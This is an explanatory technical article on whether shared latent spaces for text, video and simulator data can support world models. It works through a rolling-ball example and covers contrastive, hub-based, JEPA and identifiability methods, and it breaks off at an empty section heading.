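# Shared latent representations of text, video and simulation data as a route to world models

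## One process observed through text, video and simulation

A shared latent representation is a single space of learned vectors that represents different kinds of data, such as sentences, video clips and the numerical output of a physics simulator. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, usually given some action. If a sentence, a video and a simulation of the same event all map to the same point in the space, that point might represent the event itself, and a model that uses such points might learn how events unfold. This depends largely on whether the records match because they reflect what happened or because they share a surface feature that has no bearing on what happens next.

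### The ball, recorded three ways

A red ball rolls off a table 0.8 metres high, leaving the edge at 1 metre per second. Without air resistance, it falls for about 0.4 seconds and lands about 0.4 metres from the table.

A simulator's log of the fall has one row per time step, with the ball's position and velocity. Each row is enough to compute the next, so the log is sufficient for predicting the fall. It is of little use for almost anything else because, unless someone added labels, it doesn't include the ball's colour, the room around the table or the cat that nudged the ball. The log is also only as accurate as the simulator's equations, so the ball will never bounce if the programmer left out bouncing.

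A video at 30 frames per second has about twelve frames of the fall. Each frame shows how the scene looks, but the motion is recorded only in the differences between frames. A single frame of the ball near the edge looks the same whether the ball is rolling towards the drop, rolling away from it or sitting still. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) measured how well velocity can be recovered from different inputs in CartPole, a simulated cart with a pole hinged to it. They trained small networks to read velocity out of the internal vectors of two world models, and scored the error so that 100% is no better than a network trained on scrambled answers. The error was 10 to 11% with three frames as input and about 130% with one. Supplying the true velocities reduced it to between 1 and 2%.

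The caption "a red ball rolls off a table" names the objects and the event but gives no height, speed or duration, and it leaves out the landing. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) attribute such gaps to people's habit in conversation of leaving out whatever the listener can take for granted. In one of their examples, someone captioning a picture of a boy throwing a ball is unlikely to add that the ball will then fall. They estimate that only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned web images, contain language that places events in time. The figure is 0.1% for spatial relations and 1.7% for counting, while the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2%. These estimates are rough, based on a keyword search and a hand check of 100 examples of each type, but such language would still be rare if they were off by a factor of three. Captions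 also omit many objects. In a set of 500 densely labelled photographs, *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) counted about eight main objects per image, of which a caption mentioned 2.7 on average.

The video and the caption both show that the ball is red, which has no effect on its fall. The ball's speed at the edge, which determines where it lands, is in the video but not in the caption. The information two records share can therefore be quite different from the information a predictor needs, and this mismatch causes most of the difficulties with shared spaces.

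### Notation and terms

The usual notation separates what happens from how somebody recorded it:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

x(t) = g(s(t), ν)

The *latent state* s is the set of variables that determine what the process does next, whether or not anyone observes them. For the ball in flight, these are its horizontal position p, height h, horizontal velocity u and vertical velocity v. The function f advances the state over a short step Δt by replacing p with p + uΔt, h with h + vΔt and v with v − 9.8Δt, and it leaves u unchanged. The action a is whatever an agent does to the ball, such as a push, and is zero during free fall.

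The function g turns a state into an observation x. Each *modality*, or observation channel, has its own g, which might produce a row of numbers, a frame or some words. The symbol ν stands for *nuisance*, information that belongs to one recording and not to the scene, such as the camera angle or the choice of "tumbles" over "rolls". Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider write their environments in this form without ν, which comes from *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026). That paper notes that the camera angle is a nuisance only for matching modalities, since a world model that acts through a camera has to keep track of it. Captions fit this form only loosely, because one caption covers a whole stretch of states and leaves most of each state unspecified.

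An *encoder* is a network that turns an observation into a vector, called the observation's *embedding*, z. In a *shared latent space*, embeddings from several modalities can be compared directly or after one simple map, such as a rotation. *Alignment* here means agreement between the embeddings of different modalities, not the alignment of AI systems with human values. Training usually relies on *positive pairs*, which are pairs of observations that the training procedure treats as views of the same thing, such as a frame of the ball and its caption, or two people's captions of one clip.

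In the narrow sense used here, a world model is a learned stand-in for f that predicts z(t+1) from z(t) and a(t). The term is used more loosely elsewhere. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace it from an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a module predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions, to video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, over which researchers still disagree. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), Zhu warns against confusing z with s. The state s belongs to the environment, while a network builds the embedding z from observations, and the two need not correspond one to one.

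### Three claims that often run together

People who are hopeful about shared spaces tend to assert some mixture of the following:

- The training claim: given suitable data, engineers can train encoders for several modalities to share a space.
- The convergence claim: models trained separately, on different modalities, come to resemble each other anyway.
- The dynamics claim: a shared space supports accurate prediction of what happens next.

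The claim about training is the least controversial. *MatBind* (2026), for example, describes a working shared space for several kinds of materials data, including crystal structures, X-ray diffraction patterns and text. However, the shared space matched crystal structures to diffraction patterns less well than a model trained on that pair alone.

But success at this is weak evidence of convergence, because the training objective rewarded the agreement. As a control, *DuoJEPA* (2026) trained two encoders of satellite data without the objective that had tied them together, and the encoders were only weakly related. This doesn't refute the convergence claim either, because the positive pairs were altered versions of a single observation, and the paper leaves open what would happen with two separate observations of each scene.

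The best-known version of the convergence claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that larger and better models of text and images approach one common statistical picture of reality. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) supports it partly with an idealised argument about which events occur close together in time. Its measure of closeness is symmetric, so "ball on table" and "ball on floor" get the same score whichever comes first, and running every sequence of events backwards would not change the scores. Two models could therefore agree perfectly in this sense and contain no information about which way balls fall. Huh and colleagues describe the result as capturing certain pairwise statistics of the world, which is less than a transition function. Balestriero and LeCun, who prove a theorem of the same general kind, state that their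 analysis does not cover world models that predict one embedding from another given an action.

Experiments also show that convergence between representations does not always match how well models capture dynamics. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained predictors of the same design on top of seven frozen image encoders, then compared each predictor's internal geometry with that of a reference model that planned well. The predictor built on ResNet, an older type of image network, was the least similar to the reference throughout. On a maze task it still reached the goal in 76% of trials, slightly more than three models from the reference's family (72 to 74%), which resembled the reference most. On a block-pushing task, the ResNet model succeeded in 26% of trials, compared with 88 to 90% for those three. Because resemblance went with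 success in only one of the two environments, a resemblance score can't replace a test of prediction.

### The case for combining channels

Text covers nearly everything people talk about, including things no camera can film. It also states causes, such as "the cat knocked it off", that twelve frames of a falling ball do not contain. Video is abundant and shows how things move in detail nobody would bother to write down.

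Simulation gives researchers two things that are otherwise hard to get: the true state, against which they can check a model's predictions, and the ability to intervene. A researcher can double the height of the table, rerun the program, and find that the fall takes 0.57 seconds instead of 0.4, but nobody has film of the same ball leaving the taller table in exactly the same way. Zhu notes that a model trained to predict video without action labels implicitly averages over whatever the people in the footage did, which makes it less useful for predicting what would follow from a different action.

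Current systems mix sources for roughly these reasons. The training pool of *SWAM* (2026), a model that handles both world prediction and robot action, has about 10,900 hours of general video and 11,000 hours of first-person video, which supply pairings of language with images. Another 15,300 hours come from demonstrations with a handheld gripper and 9,800 from robots, and these add states and actions where usable recordings of them exist. There is some evidence that general video, which is easier to collect, helps models predict the effects of actions. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that receives four frames and a navigation command in ordinary text, and predicts the next view. It did best when its training included general-purpose video as well as navigation data. This is encouraging, but predicting the view after a camera moves is very different from predicting collisions.

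### The case against

One objection is that video and simulation are unnecessary because text is enough. Ilya Sutskever argued in a 2023 interview, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, that a network which predicts text well enough must learn something about the process that produced it. In his words, "This text is actually a projection of the world." For example, knowing about falling helps predict the words after "the ball rolled off the table and". Zhu gives a more formal version. If a sequence lists observations and actions in order, then predicting the next item includes predicting the next observation from the history and the latest action, which is what a world model does. He adds that plausible continuations don't guarantee accurate predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long horizons.

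The gaps that Kamath and colleagues found are evidence against the text-only view, but weaker evidence than they first appear, because their figures concern captions and similar image-text data. Text also includes physics textbooks, which contain the equations for the fall, though it rarely includes the measurements for this particular ball.

Others hold that perception has to come first. Zidan and colleagues report the common criticism that language models work in a discrete, relatively low-dimensional space of text tokens and so lack a grounded understanding of a continuous physical world. They connect this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess has been easier to automate than the sensory and motor skills of animals. The data sources do differ in this way, but giving a model camera images doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In the CartPole experiments, three frames of pixels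 contained the motion, but the two models given them extracted it badly, with velocity errors roughly ten times those of the same models given the simulator's state.

The most serious objection for world models seems to be that a single common space is the wrong goal. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) finds that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently. It borrows the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the perceptual world specific to each kind of organism, such as the thermal gradients a tick senses or the echoes a bat hears. The paper suggests thinking of two overlapping worlds instead of one ideal form.

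*Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that an encoder cannot be fully aligned with another modality and also keep all the predictive information in its own. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) proves that no number of paired examples lets one modality recover the part of another's embedding that it cannot predict. In the ball example, a space that keeps only what the caption and the video share will keep "red" and drop the speed. A designer could give each modality a private region alongside the shared one, but then the shared region would no longer serve as a world model by itself.

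### Kinds of evidence

Theorems can prove that encoders must agree, or that a hidden state is recoverable, if certain conditions hold. They are usually weakest in how well those conditions match real data. For example, the argument of Huh and colleagues strictly requires every observation to determine the underlying event, but the sentence "a red ball rolls off a table" could describe many different falls.

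Measurements on separately trained models can show that two networks organise the same examples in similar ways, but they are much worse at showing what the shared structure represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlation-based methods cannot settle this, and that some of the reported alignment may be spurious. Suppose one direction in an embedding space responds whenever the ball nears the edge of the table. It might represent "about to fall" or merely "table edge in view", and if the two always occur together in the data, correlation cannot distinguish them.

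Experiments that change only the training data or only the objective give better evidence about causes. If adding video improves predictions of the fall and adding the same amount of text does not, the video probably caused the improvement, though perhaps only for models of that size and design.

Checks against a simulator's true state test the dynamics claim most directly, because they compare predicted motion with actual motion. So far, these checks are easiest to run in very simple simulated worlds. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose a pendulum, a cart and pole, and a two-jointed arm for their simplicity, reasoning that a model that fails on these is unlikely to do better on harder systems.

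Tests of physical and social reasoning are much broader. A model that correctly predicts where the ball will land has shown a useful ability, but the answer alone isn't enough to tell whether it came from a shared space or a memorised formula. Social questions are even harder to check, because a simulator can log the ball's velocity at every step, but outside scripted scenes there is no comparable log of what the person watching it believed.

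## How training places different modalities in one space

Engineers can train encoders to share a space in four main ways, or they can fit a map between trained encoders without changing them. These methods optimize for different things, so a match between a video and its caption is stronger evidence under some methods than under others.

### Canonical correlation analysis

The oldest relative of these methods is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical technique that Harold Hotelling published in 1936. It finds what two sets of measurements have in common. Suppose a simulator's log and a video both record 1,000 falls of the ball. The log gives the table height, the speed at the edge and the ball's mass. The video gives the number of frames the ball spends in the air, the distance in pixels to the landing spot, and the brightness of the room. CCA finds a weighted sum of the log's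 columns and a weighted sum of the video's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the falls. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If mass and brightness vary independently of everything else, CCA gives them weights near zero, because neither helps predict anything in the other record.

Czinner (2026), in *The 90-year-old idea behind JEPA models*, puts this in modern notation. X and Y are the two tables of data, centred so that each column averages zero, with one row for each of the n falls. CCA chooses weight matrices A and B, which give the embeddings Zx = XA and Zy = YB, so as to

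maximise trace(Zxᵀ Zy) / n, subject to Zxᵀ Zx / n = Zyᵀ Zy / n = I

The trace adds up the correlations between matching coordinates. The constraint, called whitening, requires each coordinate to have variance 1 and to be uncorrelated with the other coordinates of the same embedding. With k coordinates, the average squared distance between matched embeddings is then 2k minus twice the trace, so maximising the trace is the same as minimising the distance. Without the constraint, setting A and B to zero would make the distance zero but the embeddings useless.

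CCA can only use weighted sums. The ball's landing distance is its speed at the edge multiplied by its fall time, and no weighted sum of speed and height gives that product exactly. Deep CCA, a 2013 version, removes this limit by using neural networks, but neural networks still need the whitening constraint or an equivalent.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning does that job with wrong answers. Training takes a batch of N videos with their captions, encodes everything, scales each embedding to length 1 and computes the similarity of every video to every caption. The usual loss is InfoNCE, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. For video i it is

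L(i) = −log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) ]

Here s(i,j) is the similarity between video i and caption j, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption among those in the batch, so the loss is low when that probability is high. Models for images and text usually apply the loss in both directions, from image to caption and from caption to image.

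Suppose a video of the ball has similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to three captions, of which the first is correct:

| Temperature | Probability of correct caption (0.8) | Probability of caption at 0.5 | Probability of caption at 0.2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

The similarities are the same in both rows, but the loss on this example is near zero at temperature 0.1 and still near its starting value at temperature 1. At temperature 1 it could never get close to zero, because similarities between vectors of length 1 stay between −1 and 1. Even similarities of 1, −1 and −1 would give the correct caption a probability of only 0.79.

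Temperature also controls how training divides its push among the wrong captions. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, show that each wrong answer's share of the push is proportional to exp(s/τ). In the example, the wrong caption with similarity 0.5 takes 95% of the push at temperature 0.1 and 57% at temperature 1, although the total push is about the same (0.50 and 0.56). In their image experiments, the model learned nothing useful when the temperature was taken to zero, where only the nearest wrong answer counts. When it was taken to infinity, where every wrong answer gets an equal push, the features were clearly worse than with the ordinary loss.

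A low temperature can cause problems because the nearest wrong answer is often nearly right. If a batch has two clips of red balls rolling off tables, either caption would suit either clip, but the loss pushes each clip away from the other's caption. Wang and Liu found that a moderate temperature reasonably balanced separating examples with tolerating similar ones. CLIP, the image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, learns its temperature during training. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) reports that this temperature starts at 0.07 and ends at 0.01. At 0.01, a lead of just 0.05 in similarity gives the correct caption odds of about 148 to 1 over another caption.

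Taking the logarithm splits the loss in two:

L(i) = −s(i,i)/τ + log Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ)

At temperature 0.1 the example gives −8 + 8.05. The first term falls as the video and its caption move together, and the second falls as the video moves away from the captions in general. Wang and Isola (2020) prove in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that, as the number of wrong answers goes to infinity, only an encoder that gives both members of each pair the same embedding minimises the first term. They also prove that, in this limit, spreading the embeddings evenly over the sphere minimises the second term, if any encoder can do so. The second term replaces CCA's whitening, because it penalises an encoder that gives every input the same vector. Their proof assumes one encoder for both members of a pair. With separate encoders for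 video and text, moving the two modalities apart can also lower the second term. Mager and colleagues think this is a cause of the modality gap, the tendency of each modality to occupy its own region of the space.

This training does not determine which information the embeddings encode. Van den Oord and colleagues show that log N minus the average loss is a lower bound on the information the two sides share, so a low loss in a large batch proves that they share a lot. That information could be about the ball's colour, because if no other clip in the batch has a red ball, "red" is enough to pick out the right caption.

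The choice of wrong answers matters a lot. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network to pick out the true embedding of upcoming speech from a set of wrong ones, then measured how well a linear classifier could identify speech sounds from the network's features. Accuracy was 64.6% when the wrong answers came from the whole batch, and 57.3% when wrong answers from the same recording were excluded. A wrong answer from the same recording has the same voice and background as the true one, so the network has to use what is being said to tell them apart. For the ball, the equivalent wrong answers would be frames from other moments of the same fall, which have the same colours and room and differ mainly in the ball's position.

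Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the choice among captions with a separate yes-or-no judgement on each pair. Their loss for one pair is

log(1 + exp(−y(t·s + b)))

where y is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and training learns t and b from starting values of 10 and −10. At those values the ball's correct pair, with similarity 0.8, gets a probability of only 0.12 and a loss of 2.1. InfoNCE at the equivalent temperature gave it a loss of 0.05, because InfoNCE depends only on how far the correct caption leads the others, and adding 0.1 to every similarity would not change it. The pairwise loss worked better in batches of fewer than about 16,000 pairs. Zhai and colleagues went as far as a million pairs per batch, but for both losses most of the benefit had run out at around 32,000.

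### Anchoring several modalities to a hub

Contrastive learning needs paired data, but hardly any exists for many combinations of modalities, such as thermal images and sound. In *ImageBind*, Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by pairing each of the other modalities with images: captions from the web, soundtracks from videos, depth and thermal images of the same scenes, and motion-sensor readings from head-mounted cameras. They froze existing image and text encoders and used InfoNCE to train the other encoders to match the image embeddings.

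None of the audio clips used in training came with text, but the model could still label sounds in words. To classify a sound, it embeds the sound and a short phrase for each possible label, then picks the label whose phrase is nearest to the sound. It correctly labeled 66.9% of clips in ESC, a test with 50 kinds of sound, where guessing would get about 3%. AudioCLIP, an earlier model trained on audio with text labels, scored 68.6%.

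The reason is geometric. If the embeddings of the ball's thud and the caption are both close to that of the picture of the ball hitting the floor, they can't be very far from each other. A cosine similarity of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, so two embeddings that each have this similarity to the picture may be 74 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.28. If each has a similarity to the picture below about 0.71, their similarity to each other can be negative. Their actual similarity also depends on whether they differ from the picture in the same direction, which no term in the loss controls.

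A hub also passes on only the information it represents. Take captions as the hub, and two falls at 1 and 2 metres per second, both captioned "a red ball rolls off a table". Training pulls both videos and both simulator logs towards the same point. The speed is in each video and in each log, but nothing in this training rewards matching a video to the right log. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hub-Spectral Activation of Latent Multimodal Knowledge*, prove a general version for linear relationships. If A and B are the embeddings of two modalities trained only against a hub H, then data on A with H and on B with H determine just this part of the relationship between them:

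K = Cov(A,H) · Cov(H,H)⁻¹ · Cov(H,B)

K can't have more independent directions than the hub's embeddings have. For example, if the hub has only ten distinct captions, K can have at most nine independent directions.

Guo and colleagues also measured how often ImageBind put the right match in its top ten, for pairs of modalities that never met in training. They compared this with a linear map fitted using only the hub (that is, pairs of each modality with images), and with small networks trained directly on the pair in question, on top of the same frozen encoders:

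| Pair | ImageBind as released (%) | Linear map fitted through images (%) | Trained on the pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and audio | 75.2 | 82.1 | 84.6 |
| Text and thermal | 7.7 | 70.5 | 74.7 |
| Depth and thermal | 0.3 | 11.7 | 15.8 |

The text and thermal encoders had clearly kept plenty of common information, but they encoded it in different directions, which plain similarity doesn't account for. For depth and thermal images, even direct training did poorly, so there may be little for any simple method to find. The middle column probably overstates the hub's performance somewhat, because the map was fitted on data from the same collections as the test. *BrokenBind* (2026) attributes much of the weak matching between modalities that were never paired in training to mismatches between datasets, and fitting on the test's own collection would reduce those mismatches.

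Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *LanguageBind*, chose text as the hub, arguing that most uses involve matching something to words. They froze a text encoder and trained encoders for video, audio, depth and infrared to match its embeddings. Their model labelled depth images of rooms correctly 65.1% of the time, 11 points better than ImageBind. This is good evidence for using text as the hub when the task is to name things, but much weaker evidence for other tasks. Jeong, Namgung and colleagues (2024), in *Anchors Aweigh! Sail for Optimal Unified Multi-Modal Representations*, argue against any fixed hub because a poor hub encoder limits what every other modality can share with it, and the loss ignores information that the other modalities share only with each other. They instead use the average of all the modalities' embeddings as the hub, but this requires examples recorded in several modalities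 at once, which a fixed hub was meant to make unnecessary.

The materials model *MatBind* uses a different kind of hub, a crystal's atomic structure, from which its other modalities derive. Text descriptions and the density of states (how many electron states a material has at each energy) were never paired in training, but they matched each other better than structures matched diffraction patterns, which were paired. Density of states and diffraction patterns matched poorly, perhaps because they share little information. The conditions were favourable, since the diffraction patterns were simulated from the structures and the descriptions were generated automatically. Still, the results suggest that the simulator's state would be a better hub for the ball than a caption, at least for scenes that have a simulator.

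### Predicting embeddings

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, needs no wrong answers. Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, breaks it into steps. One encoder, f, embeds what the model can see, x. Another encoder, f′, embeds the target, y. A predictor, p, then guesses the target's embedding, and training reduces the error:

L = ‖p(f(x)) − f′(y)‖²

For the ball, x could be the first six frames of the fall and y the next six. The predictor can only succeed if f keeps what determines the later frames, such as the ball's speed. f′ can drop whatever is unpredictable, such as the grain in the picture, which a model trained to predict pixels would have to try to predict. The target can also be in another modality. VL-JEPA, for example, predicts the embedding of a text answer from a video and a question. In that case, the shared space is the one where predictions are compared with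 targets, and the raw video embeddings need not resemble the text embeddings.

A feature can be predictable without being relevant, so Litman seems too optimistic in arguing that this pressure leaves the encoder with meaning and structure. The wallpaper behind the ball, for example, is the same in every frame, so the encoder isn't penalized for representing it in great detail. Predicting further ahead may help with features that only persist for a moment, but the wallpaper would remain just as predictable. In the speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues, accuracy at identifying speech sounds rose from 28.5% when the network predicted two steps ahead to 64.6% when it predicted up to twelve.

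The objective also has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which both encoders give every input the same vector, the predictor outputs that vector too, and the error is zero. Czinner points out that the objective is essentially that of CCA without the whitening constraint. When Jürgen Schmidhuber claimed that a system of his from 1992 was essentially the same as JEPA, Yann LeCun, who introduced JEPA, answered that the hard part had always been preventing collapse and making it work at scale.

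One remedy is to make the target encoder a slowly updated copy of the other encoder, f. After each training step, its weights θ′ become mθ′ + (1 − m)θ, where θ are f's current weights and m is just below 1. The prediction error never adjusts θ′ directly. This makes collapse unlikely in practice but doesn't rule it out, because encoders that give every input the same representation would still have zero error. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) also lists the simpler option of freezing the target encoder. This prevents collapse in that encoder, though it also means the encoder can't learn to represent anything it missed.

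VICReg (2021) adds two penalties to the loss. A variance penalty applies when a coordinate's standard deviation across the batch falls below a set level, which rules out a constant embedding. A covariance penalty applies when different coordinates correlate, because the variance penalty alone would allow all the coordinates to be identical. Together, the penalties are a soft form of the whitening in CCA.

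SIGReg, the method in *LeJEPA* (2025), goes further and pushes the whole distribution of embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell curve in every direction, by checking it along many individual directions. The paper proves that this shape minimises the worst-case error on later tasks, under its assumptions, and reports that training then works without a slow copy on more than 60 network designs. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, argue against this target and found that SIGReg does not reach it in practice. They also show that the term pulling pairs together works against it, because that term ties an embedding's length to its direction, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent. Their looser version constrains length and direction separately. On ImageNet-1k, a standard image collection, it matched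 LeJEPA's accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes over the data, and its final accuracy was 1.8 points higher. This is a fairly strong argument against requiring an exact Gaussian, but not against regularising the distribution in some way.

These remedies make the embeddings vary, but they don't determine which features of the input the embeddings represent. An encoder that represented only the wallpaper across thousands of differently decorated rooms could satisfy them all.

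To turn a video JEPA into a world model in the narrow sense, engineers give the predictor the action as well:

L = ‖p(f(x(t)), a(t)) − f′(x(t+1))‖²

Suppose the ball is at rest on the table, and a hand outside the frame pushes it left in half the clips and right in the other half. If the predictor isn't given the action, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the two resulting embeddings, which may not correspond to anything that ever happens. Adding the action as an input lets the predictor learn both outcomes. It can then use each prediction as the starting point for the next, which is called a latent rollout, and a planner can compare several sequences of pushes and choose the one that ends nearest to a goal. If text shares the space, the goal could in principle be a sentence such as "the ball is on the floor", which is one of the more practical reasons to want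 a space that is both shared and predictive.

### One network for every modality

The fourth family has no loss that compares embeddings. Engineers cut each modality into pieces, such as word fragments, square patches of video frames or digits from a simulator's log, and turn each piece into a vector of the same size. One network processes them all in a single sequence. A common objective is to predict each piece from those before it:

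L = −Σᵢ log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where q is the probability the network gives to the piece that actually comes next. Other versions hide some pieces and train the network to fill them in, or use a different loss for continuous patches.

If a training sequence contains the frames of the fall, then the caption, then the log, the network can predict "red" better by using the frames, and it can predict the log's first row better if it has extracted the ball's position and speed. The objective therefore rewards using one modality to predict another. Unlike a caption-matching loss, it can directly reward extracting speed, provided that the training data put video and logs in the same sequence. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (2026) calls the result implicit alignment, because the alignment emerges from a later objective and no part of the loss imposes it.

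Sharing weights doesn't guarantee a shared space. The network might equally well handle video and text in separate internal directions and connect them only where a prediction requires it. If the training sequences never mix modalities, nothing in the objective favors similar vectors for a video of the fall and a description of it, except that reusing the same machinery may be efficient. It's also less clear which vectors to compare, since the network produces one for every piece of the input at every layer, and a researcher has to choose which to treat as the embedding. If the vectors do match, though, the match is more interesting evidence than one in CLIP, because the network wasn't trained with a matching loss.

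The amount of data in each modality matters too. If each of the twelve frames becomes 256 patches, the video contributes 3,072 pieces and the caption perhaps eight. Unless the engineers reweight the loss, nearly all of it comes from the patches, many of which show only background such as wallpaper. Predicting text can also involve learning unimportant detail. Chen and colleagues give the example of asking what happens when someone flips a light switch. "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both good answers, but they have no words in common. A network trained to predict the exact words has to learn which phrasing is used, while a model that predicts embeddings can place both answers close together.

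### Maps fitted after training

Another approach is to train the encoders separately, freeze them and look for a simple map between their spaces. The raw coordinates of two embeddings can't be compared directly because their numbering is arbitrary. *Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models* (2026) compared separately trained encoders for a pulse sensor and a motion sensor and found almost no correlation between their raw coordinates, but substantial correspondence after fitting a map.

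The strictest common choice is a rotation (or reflection). Given paired embeddings aᵢ and bᵢ, the method called orthogonal Procrustes finds the matrix R that

minimises Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − R bᵢ‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of M = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢᵀ. For example, suppose a video encoder puts "ball on table" at (1, 0) and "ball on floor" at (0, 1), while a text encoder puts them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn clockwise takes the text embeddings exactly onto the video embeddings.

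Balestriero and LeCun show that when two k-dimensional embeddings differ only by a rotation, k pairs are enough to find it, as long as they span the space. The averages and covariances of unpaired data can't identify the rotation, because rotating whitened data leaves both unchanged. More detailed structure in the data sometimes can. For example, researchers have used a rotation to align word embeddings from different languages without any translated pairs. When the two spaces have different sizes, Balestriero and LeCun instead fit a linear map with orthonormal rows. Although its form is simple, such a map between 768 and 384 dimensions has about 220,000 free parameters.

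A rotation preserves every distance and angle within a space, so if it brings matching examples together, including examples not used to fit it, the two encoders must already have arranged those examples in much the same way. A more flexible map can stretch some directions and ignore others, which makes it more useful but weaker evidence of a shared arrangement. In the ImageBind tests, Guo and colleagues also tried rotating each modality onto the image embeddings. For text and audio, this worked about as well as the unrestricted linear map (83.3% against 82.1%), but it did worse for text and thermal images (61.2% against 70.5%) and for depth and thermal images (4.4% against 11.7%). The modalities in those last two pairs had some structure in common, but not in the same proportions.

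A rotation can align two spaces well without showing which properties both spaces represent. If the test examples show balls, cats and cars, the rotation could match nearly all of them correctly even if neither encoder represents how fast anything is moving.

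## When paired observations are enough to recover a shared state

Two teams could train encoders on the same recordings of the ball and both reach the lowest possible loss, yet only one team's embeddings might represent speed. Theorems about *identifiability* give conditions under which this can't happen. A latent variable is identifiable if the data and a list of assumptions determine it up to a stated ambiguity, such as an unknown choice of units. As *Beyond ICA* (2026) points out, this definition assumes the data distribution is known exactly. Identifiability is therefore about what unlimited data could determine, and proving it doesn't show that a real training run will succeed.

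### One recording with an unknown mixing

Suppose the height of the table and the ball's speed at the edge vary independently from fall to fall, and an observer records only where the ball lands and the angle at which it hits the floor. Anyone who knows the physics can calculate the height and speed from those two numbers. Now suppose the observer knows only that the recorded numbers are some smooth, invertible mixture of two independent sources.

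Requiring the sources to be independent and to determine the recording isn't enough to find the height and the speed. We can replace each landing distance with its percentile among all the falls, and each angle with its percentile among falls that landed at the same distance. The second percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every landing distance, so the two percentiles are independent. Together they determine the original recording, so they meet the requirements for being the sources. But the first is landing distance on a new scale, and landing distance depends on both height and speed. Starting with the angle instead would give another pair that also meets the requirements.

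Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen used a construction of this kind in 1999 to prove that independent samples from one unknown nonlinear mixing do not determine its sources. More data wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes exact percentiles. If the mixing is linear, however, independent sources can be recovered, up to order and scale, as long as at most one of them is Gaussian.

### What a second recording adds

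Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, prove that a second recording can remove the ambiguity. In their simplest case,

x₁ = g₁(s) and x₂ = g₂(s̃)

where s̃ is a copy of the sources s in which noise has disturbed each source separately, and g₁ and g₂ are unknown invertible mixings. They train a classifier to distinguish matched pairs, which come from the same fall, from mismatched ones. The ideal classifier computes how much likelier a pair is under matching than under chance, and the logarithm of that ratio is a sum with one term per source. One term compares height with noisy height, and another compares speed with noisy speed. If the classifier has to be a sum of this form, an encoder that blends height and speed generally can't reproduce the ratio. The encoder therefore recovers each source, up to an invertible rescaling such as metres to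 feet or to a logarithm.

Recovering the shared state with a classifier requires the two views to be "sufficiently distinct", which roughly means that the noise must affect different source values differently enough. Additive Gaussian noise of constant size does not meet this condition when there are two or more sources. For example, if height and speed are both Gaussian with the same spread, and the noise on each is Gaussian and equally large, then rotating the two axes by 45 degrees changes nothing the classifier could detect.

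The bigger limitation for physical systems is that the sources must be independent. Table height and edge speed might be independent, but a falling ball's height and vertical velocity are not, because the ball moves faster the further it has fallen.

Without assuming independence, we have to accept a weaker result. For linear mixtures, *Nonlinear Multiview Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2019) restates a proof that canonical correlation analysis (CCA) recovers whatever two recordings share, up to an invertible matrix, however strong the parts specific to each recording are. Large changes in the room's lighting, for example, would dominate a method that looks for the largest variation in the video, but they wouldn't prevent CCA from recovering what the recordings share.

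Lyu, Fu and colleagues (2021) extend this to nonlinear mixtures in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*. They assume that each view is an unknown invertible function of a shared part and a private part, and that the two parts are independent. They prove that invertible, whitened encoders with maximally correlated outputs recover the shared part up to an unknown invertible function. Forcing each encoder's shared and private outputs to be independent recovers the private parts as well.

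The shared variables can now depend on one another in any way, but the encoder recovers them only as a *block*. The embedding contains all the information about height and speed, though no single coordinate has to represent either. It could equally well encode landing distance and impact angle, which is the same ambiguity that made the single recording unsatisfactory. This ambiguity matters less for a world model than for a scientist who wants to read off the speed, since a flexible predictor can use either pair.

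### Shared factors in different modalities

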